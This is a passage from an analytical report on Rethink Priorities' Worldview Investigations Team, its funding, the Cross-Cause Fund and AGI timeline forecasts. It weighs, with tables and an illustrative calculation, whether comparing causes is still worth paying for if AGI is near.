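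The requirement for data probably favors global health, where researchers have run many trials. There is much less to measure in catastrophic risk, and Rethink Priorities says in *Cross-Cause Fund* that it has less confidence in that part of the model. It updates the recommended division periodically and plans to add more causes.

One commenter on the launch thought the team's backgrounds might bias the result. The commenter wrote that half of the researchers had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. The commenter had used the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests, which is a weak method. But the worry is reasonable, because the shrimp example shows how much can depend on a single judgment about animals, and two members of the team had worked closely on the project that produced those judgments. Publishing the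 assumptions and letting donors change them reduces the problem for donors who know enough to choose their own, but many people give to a managed fund because they don't want to make those choices.

Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round. That is slightly less than the Worldview Investigations Team spent in all of 2025, though the team's research also serves people who never give to the fund. Rethink Priorities charges no management fee and says it relies on individual donors to pay for the research behind the fund, so growth in the fund brings the researchers no income unless its donors also give to them directly.

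### The team's money

Rethink Priorities aims to have enough money in each department for at least 12 months of work. On September 30, 2025, only global health had reached that target. The table uses figures from Davis and colleagues to show how many months of work each of its four established research departments could fund. Each figure is the money in hand divided by estimated monthly spending in 2025.

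| Department | In hand | 2025 spending | Months covered | Extra sought through 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | $1,265,000 | $1,035,000 | 14.7 | $1,785,000 |
| Animal welfare | $1,405,000 | $1,595,000 | 10.6 | $2,185,000 |
| Surveys | $220,000 | $355,000 | 7.4 | $305,000 |
| Worldview Investigations | $445,000 | $825,000 | 6.5 | $2,000,000 |

The Worldview Investigations Team was $380,000 short of its target. It also wanted to grow faster than the others, seeking an additional $2 million, about 2.4 times what it had spent in 2025. Of the $2 million, $825,000 was for cross-cause prioritization, as much as the whole team had spent in 2025.

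The global health team had better sources of income, including foundations that paid it for studies. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to $1.5 million over three years for the team's general operations, according to Longterm Wiki. Spread evenly, that would cover almost half of the team's annual spending. Open Philanthropy had also promised to match gifts to the team through 2027. By late 2025 the team had received about $100,000 in qualifying gifts and another $150,000 in pledges.

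Open Philanthropy has also supported the Worldview Investigations Team. Its *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* describes a $2.1 million grant that covered the team, four other research programs and IAPS. But few donors pay for comparisons between causes, so the difference in income probably reflects demand for the research more than its quality.

It is unclear how much of the $825,000 Rethink Priorities raised. At its 2025 rate of spending, the Worldview Investigations Team would have spent its restricted money by mid-April 2026. It was still working in May, when the fund opened, and recruiting in June, so it must have received new money or used Rethink Priorities' unrestricted reserves, which the organization tries to keep at about three months of spending. To continue to the end of 2026 without growing, the team needed about $586,000 beyond what it had in September 2025.

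Rethink Priorities has since said that it plans to expand its global health, animal welfare and Worldview Investigations teams in 2027 to take on new priorities across causes, including those that transformative AI creates. The plan suggests that the Worldview Investigations Team came through 2026 in reasonable condition, but it doesn't show that donors paid for the cross-cause expansion, because the team could have grown on money for AI.

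Staff time was also short. In January 2026 a staff member promised to email the reader who had offered $2,000 to plan more work on comparing species. In mid-March the reader asked on the same page whether the email was still coming. The small delay proves little, but the offer was for research that the team's comparisons depend on.

### AI within the team

The Worldview Investigations Team began studying AI itself while comparing it with other causes. In 2025 it built the Digital Consciousness Model, which combines rival theories of consciousness to assess how far an AI system has the features that matter under each theory. It also estimated how many digital minds might exist by 2050 and worked with fellows of the Future Impact Group on technical AI research. Its other main products that year were the new version of the parliament tool, several papers on prioritization, and models that the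 Centre for Effective Altruism uses of how local effective altruism groups grow.

It planned an AI Cognition Initiative for 2026 that would continue the work on digital minds and include a technical study of AI systems' attitudes to risk. The study would examine how willing the systems are to gamble, whether this changes with the situation, and how developers might adjust it.

Rethink Priorities advertised for a researcher to run experiments on language models, with a salary of $75,900 to $125,400 and applications due by June 12, 2026. According to the posting, *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Technical Focus)* (2026), the experiments would test whether a model has stable preferences, keeps a consistent character, and can report accurately on its own internal processes. Applicants needed to know how to examine the internal workings of language models. The duties do not include comparing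 causes.

The estimate for 2050 helps donors compare causes. A donor deciding whether to support work on digital minds needs to know how many there may be and how likely they are to be conscious, just as a donor considering shrimp needs to know how many there are and whether they feel pain. The experiments on character and preference help less directly, since a donor would need several more steps to turn their results into a figure comparable with one for bednets. The study of attitudes to risk belongs to AI safety, although it grew from the team's interest in how people should treat risk when they give.

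By a rough estimate, Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team spent between half and four-fifths of its time comparing causes in early 2025. Rethink Priorities does not publish how the team divides its time, but in late 2025 it expected its planned AI Strategy team to cost a little over $130,000 per researcher. At that rate, the Worldview Investigations Team's 2025 spending would pay for about six people. In the 2025 count, the team supplied three full-time equivalents of cross-cause work, or 4.9 if it also did all of Rethink Priorities' cause prioritization.

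If the team adds one researcher for AI experiments and changes nothing else, the share of its work spent comparing causes falls to between 43 and 70 percent, even though nobody has stopped comparing causes. The Cross-Cause Fund probably raised the share in 2026, because the same people spent time building the model and choosing the recipients. These changes may have roughly canceled out.

Donors will largely decide what happens next. Davis and colleagues told potential supporters that their gifts could directly influence how much the team focused on AI, digital minds, animals or cross-cause prioritization. A team that follows restricted gifts will drift toward AI if most of its new money comes from people interested in AI, even if its managers still think comparing causes is more neglected.

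### The new donors

Davis and colleagues expected "many new major donors" to start exploring effective giving in 2026, which was one of their main arguments for funding cross-cause work. They did not say who the donors would be. The most obvious candidates are employees of AI companies, especially Anthropic, whose co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth.

Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, wrote that Coefficient Giving also expects giving from Good Ventures and other funders to increase significantly in the coming years. It is therefore spending faster now, partly to prepare programs that future donors can support. Including the new commitment, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have set aside $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028, of which $2 billion is for expanded work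 on malaria. The Worldview Investigations Team wanted $825,000 for cross-cause prioritization, less than one five-thousandth of that sum.

Rethink Priorities began preparing for the new donors in late 2025. It tested a free advice service for donors and set up an Interdisciplinary Research Hub, whose first tasks included getting ready to advise on new money. It staffed the hub with existing employees and used it to formalize the way departments lent researchers to each other. A group with a slightly different name, the Interdisciplinary Research Team, later helped the Worldview Investigations Team run the Cross-Cause Fund, so the hub apparently contributed to comparing causes.

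Anyone can contribute to Rethink Priorities' pooled fund. According to Rethink Priorities, people who give at least $500,000 can submit a preferred split of the money, worked out with Donor Compass. Donors who want more control can open a donor-advised fund, a personal charitable account from which they recommend grants over time. Charityvest, a registered charity, legally sponsors the accounts, and Rethink Priorities supplies the research. In the United States, donors can usually take the tax deduction when they put money or shares into such an account and choose the charities later. This would suit an employee who becomes rich the year their company goes public and has not yet thought much about causes.

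So far there is little evidence of strong demand. The Cross-Cause Fund's first round was far smaller than the $20 million that Longview raised for its Frontier AI Fund in less than a year. Longview already had relationships with rich clients, though, and the Cross-Cause Fund was only months old. Many Anthropic employees still could not sell most of their shares, so 2026 was too early to test their interest.

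People who work at AI companies may also not want this kind of help. Some have already concluded that AI is the most important problem and will look for an adviser who knows the field. Others may distrust their own judgment about an industry that made them rich, or may want to give part of their money to causes unrelated to it. Rethink Priorities is better placed to help this second group, but nobody knows how large it is.

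### Other work that began or stopped in 2026

Rethink Priorities' global health team also began working with an individual philanthropist to assess how the best ways of limiting climate change compare in cost-effectiveness with the best global health programs. The 2025 count had placed this team almost entirely within one cause. The project suggests that a single interested donor can get cross-cause research started, and that researchers outside the Worldview Investigations Team have the skills for it.

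In August 2026, Rethink Priorities advertised on the EA Forum for a director of global health, at $154,000 a year, and for someone to find out where AI could reliably help its own researchers and operations staff. Neither job added directly to its capacity to compare causes. If AI tools can do much of the modeling, a small team could compare more projects, and staff numbers would become a less useful measure of capacity. The team would still have to judge how much weight to give the interests of shrimp or future people.

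Longview closed the public fund whose money it had divided among causes, and QURI stopped developing the software that many prioritization researchers use. No new research group, fellowship or grantmaking team outside Rethink Priorities is known to have started comparing global health, animals and AI in 2026.

The Centre for Effective Altruism may support comparisons between causes indirectly. A member of the team that runs its forum wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that, judging by recent conversations, the Centre's strategy from 2027 would start to cover effective altruism's work on how to do the most good. The writer added that this did not mean the Centre should do the research itself. If the Centre encourages or pays for such research, it will need researchers, and most of the few who compare causes full time already work for Rethink Priorities.

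## Whether comparing causes is still worth paying for if AGI is near

People who expect AGI within a few years have a serious argument that the few researchers who still compare causes should work on AI instead.

### The argument for specializing

Research helps a donor only if it might change what the donor does. Many donors and advisers already rank AI first, and many forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they once did. If AI work does many times as much good as the alternatives, another comparison with global health will probably favor AI again. Researchers could instead spend that time working out which AI laws or safety projects to support.

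MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, reports a blunt version of this view, which he does not share. Its supporters think that effective altruism gave people a head start of about ten years on AI, and that these people no longer need tools for exploring because they have found the key problem of their time.

*Doing Prioritization Better*, a paper from Rethink Priorities, lists conditions that favor specializing in one cause. Donors should specialize if they are very sure of their moral views and of the facts, if causes differ much more than the projects within them, or if one cause has far more expertise and money to build on. Specialists also catch mistakes that generalists miss.

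Moving the seven or so remaining cause-comparison researchers into AI work would add little to the AI workforce, since IAPS alone expected to have about 50 staff. Seven experienced people could matter more at Coefficient Giving, where staff time is the main limit on AI grants. But the movement would lose most of its capacity to compare causes.

### How close AGI looked in late 2026

The argument for specializing depends on how soon AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, updates its forecasts every few months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*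 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They meant a system so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest in the group, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50 percent.

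The group changed its forecast because METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no obstacle that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, so outsiders cannot check it. Released models also don't show the full speed-up, because part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic uses only internally. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting.

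Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expects AGI soon. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in October he predicted AGI in 2028 or 2029, after saying in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away. He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public. In April he said that AI still needed to learn continuously from experience, remember more reliably and reason more consistently.

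The best-known slow forecast is a median AGI date of 2050, from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about whether such forecasts can be graded, explains that the panel used a demanding definition: AI would have to outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it.

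The panel answered before METR's report, and forecasters who expected slow progress have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. Most forecasters expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, meaning that it would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had a stake in the result, but he found that many of his own forecasts had also been too slow.

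Progress on tests does not prove that the panel's date is wrong, because the panel's definition is closer to measures like GDP and employment than to test scores. Todd also noted that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most others had expected.

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October survey in which 22 percent of 103 AI researchers said AGI already existed. Another 44 percent expected it within five years, though 52 percent of all respondents thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. The sample was small, and the survey's definition of AGI, matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, was easier to meet than the panel's.

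AGI by 2030 therefore looked more likely in November 2026 than when 80,000 Hours adopted the premise, even though its staff had moved their forecasts to a later date early in 2026. Donors still have to allow for the possibility that AGI is decades away.

### Whether AGI would make other work useless

Even a confident forecast of AGI by 2030 would not determine which causes to fund. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025), by Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team, examines three arguments that AGI will soon make work on other causes nearly worthless.

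Optimists think superintelligent AI will solve the other problems, but the team replied that five years of progress against malaria or factory farming would still be worth having, and that intelligence cannot remove every obstacle. Doctors have excellent treatments for HIV, but political changes in the United States removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them. The team cited an estimate that such failures would cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. An AI that does what most people want might also make factory farms cheaper and larger, since most people eat meat.

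Pessimists think nothing else matters because AI will kill everyone. The team pointed out that a nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, yet few people want to stop all other work to prevent one. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, the philosopher Toby Ord's original estimate for the next hundred years, work on global health keeps its value in the other 90 percent of cases.

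Others would save their money until they can see what AI has changed. The team thought some knowledge, such as what causes a chicken to suffer, would still hold after the change, and warned that a field loses expertise when work pauses. It added that the same uncertainty would undermine much of today's work on AI.

The team suggested judging each project by what it needs to succeed, whether AI can supply it, whether opponents will also have AI, and how soon the benefits arrive. AI can help scientists develop malaria drugs, and no industry will use it to oppose them. Campaigners against factory farming will still have work to do, because meat companies will use AI to defend the farms.

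These replies show that AGI need not make other work useless, but AI work could still do far more good per dollar. One commenter raised this objection and doubted that many projects would look much better once donors took AI into account. The team offered restricting the ingredients for biological weapons as an exception. This does only modest good while few people know how to make the weapons, but becomes much more valuable if AI spreads that knowledge. The team had deliberately not tried to measure how much good AI work does compared with other causes, so the objection remains unanswered.

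### MacAskill's case for looking for new causes

MacAskill expects AI to transform the world and therefore wants effective altruists to spend more effort on choosing causes. He rejects the views that the movement has served its purpose and that it should return to its original focus on global health and animals. In his plan, about 15 percent of effective altruists would now work mainly on newer problems, such as AI-enabled coups, the rights of AI systems and the governance of space, and that share would later rise to 30 percent or more. Others would continue to work on the established causes.

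He thinks people have overlooked these problems partly because very few now look for new causes. Getting the focus slightly wrong, he argues, can mean doing ten times less good. He also expects AI fortunes to bring billions of dollars in new donations, which makes good choices more valuable. His simplest model of the movement is:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here V is the good the movement does, K is its money, L is its labor, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much money matters compared with labor. A is culture, institutions and knowledge, which include how well people choose. Raising A by 10 percent always raises V by 10 percent, so if growth in money and staff makes V five times as large, the same improvement in A does five times as much good. MacAskill warns that the real relationship is more complicated, since money cannot easily replace people and the best opportunities run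 out.

A reader replied that the movement also needs thousands of people to keep working on the problems they know, and that moving them too quickly would waste progress. MacAskill answered that the world would probably change more in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, so the old priorities were unlikely to still be right.

Forethought studies many of these problems, and MacAskill admits to an unusually strong interest in them. Most of his argument supports comparing AI problems with each other. But he sees a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass people within ten years, and he plans to reassess his focus after five years. He would then need a current comparison between AI and the other causes.

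### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows when comparing causes would be worth the cost. Suppose a dollar for global health does 1 unit of good, and a donor thinks a dollar for AI has a 70 percent chance of doing 10 units and a 30 percent chance of doing only 0.2.

- Without more information, the donor gives to AI, and each dollar does 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 7.06 units on average.
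- With perfect information, the donor switches to global health whenever AI is the worse choice, and each dollar does 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 units.

Perfect information would therefore add 0.24 units of good per dollar. Suppose a study costs $825,000, the amount Rethink Priorities sought for cross-cause work, and has a 10 percent chance of settling the question. It would then add an average of 0.024 units to each dollar it guides. The same $825,000 given to AI would do about 5.82 million units of good, so the study would have to guide at least about $243 million (5.82 million divided by 0.024) to do as much.

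The table changes only the donor's confidence that AI spending does 10 units.

| Chance that AI does 10 units | Best choice without the study | With perfect information | Gain per dollar | Money the study must guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | AI, 9.51 | 9.55 | 0.04 | $1.96 billion |
| 70% | AI, 7.06 | 7.3 | 0.24 | $243 million |
| 50% | AI, 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.4 | $105 million |
| 5% | Global health, 1 | 1.45 | 0.45 | $18 million |

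At 70 percent, the study would be worth buying only if it guided about a quarter of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026. At 95 percent, it would have to guide almost twice that $1 billion, so it would no longer be worth buying. Below about 8 percent, the donor should give to global health unless the study's results favor AI.

The study's value depends just as much on the bad outcome. If AI spending did 1.5 units at worst, it would beat global health in every case and the study would be worthless. *Prioritization when size matters*, an EA Forum post, makes a similar point about climate change, which looked unattractive because many funders already worked on it. The problem was so large and varied that research could still plausibly change the estimate a great deal.

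One commenter on Rethink Priorities' article suggested that AI might reduce the value of other work by 50 to 90 percent. Whether this weakens the case for the study depends on why AI spending might fail. If it fails because AGI is far away, bednets keep their full value when the donor would switch to them, so the $243 million figure does not change. If AGI is near but donors cannot influence it, halving the value of global health raises the figure to about $647 million, while cutting it by 80 percent or more makes the study worthless.

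The Cross-Cause Fund distributed a little over $700,000 in its first round, so the study could not justify its cost through that fund alone. It would have to influence Coefficient Giving or several of the new AI donors. If the study's own funder would otherwise have bought bednets, the $825,000 would have done only 825,000 units of good, and the amount the study needs to guide falls to about $34 million.

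A study might also do more good by reaching other kinds of donor. Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* found that moving donors from poor projects to middling ones can be as valuable as advising donors who already choose well. For instance, moving a donor from projects worth 0.1 units per dollar to projects worth 0.5 gains 0.4 units per dollar, more than the donor in the example could gain from perfect information.

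### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that the study takes no time. *How should we prioritize cause prioritization*, another EA Forum post, treats extra research into causes as a choice to act later. If the donor waited a year for the result, and the delay lowered the value of AI spending by 10 percent, the loss would be about 0.7 units per dollar. That is nearly 30 times the study's expected gain of 0.024, so the donor should keep giving while the researchers work. Their findings could influence decades of giving if AGI arrives in 2050, but little money will remain to redirect when they finish if it arrives in 2027.

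Specialists can also argue that the same money would be more useful if spent comparing AI projects. Suppose that when AI spending does 10 units of good per dollar on average, one of two projects does 15 and the other 5, but nobody knows which. Identifying the better one would add 5 units per dollar in 70 percent of cases, or 3.5 on average, almost 15 times the gain from a perfect comparison with global health.

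The choice among AI projects depends on timelines too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably matter most if AGI is two to ten years away, and that efforts to improve a future without a takeover probably matter most if AGI is more than ten years away. Recruiting students is much less valuable if companies automate AI research by the end of 2027 than if they do so in 2035. Specialists in AI therefore need to follow forecasts even if they never compare AI with other causes.

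Moral uncertainty can make comparing causes either more or less worthwhile. Some donors doubt AI spending because they give little weight to future people, and measuring AI progress won't change their minds. If this lowers the chance of settling the question from 10 percent to 1 percent, the study must guide $2.4 billion to be worth its cost. But these donors may still want a comparison that uses their own values, or a way to divide their money among several views.

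The calculation also assumes that every dollar can be moved next year, although organizations hire staff, build reputations and make long commitments. *Doing Prioritization Better* warns that specialists may resist a change even when new evidence favors it. MacAskill likewise fears that movements become attached to old priorities, as he thinks environmentalists did when they opposed nuclear power. A study is worth more before donors have committed their money to one cause, which may be the case for the new AI donors in 2026 and 2027.

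Finally, the example ignores the difficulty of rebuilding a team after it has closed. New researchers would have to learn how to compare shrimp with people and tiny risks with measured benefits, and former team members might not be free to teach them. Keeping the Worldview Investigations Team at its 2025 size for a year would cost less than a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026. This supports keeping one small team more strongly than it supports building several.

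Mowshowitz, who considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility, warns against plans that would only work if it arrives later, and also against plans that fail if AI takes longer. Moving all the remaining researchers who compare causes to AI would leave the movement poorly prepared for a slower transition.
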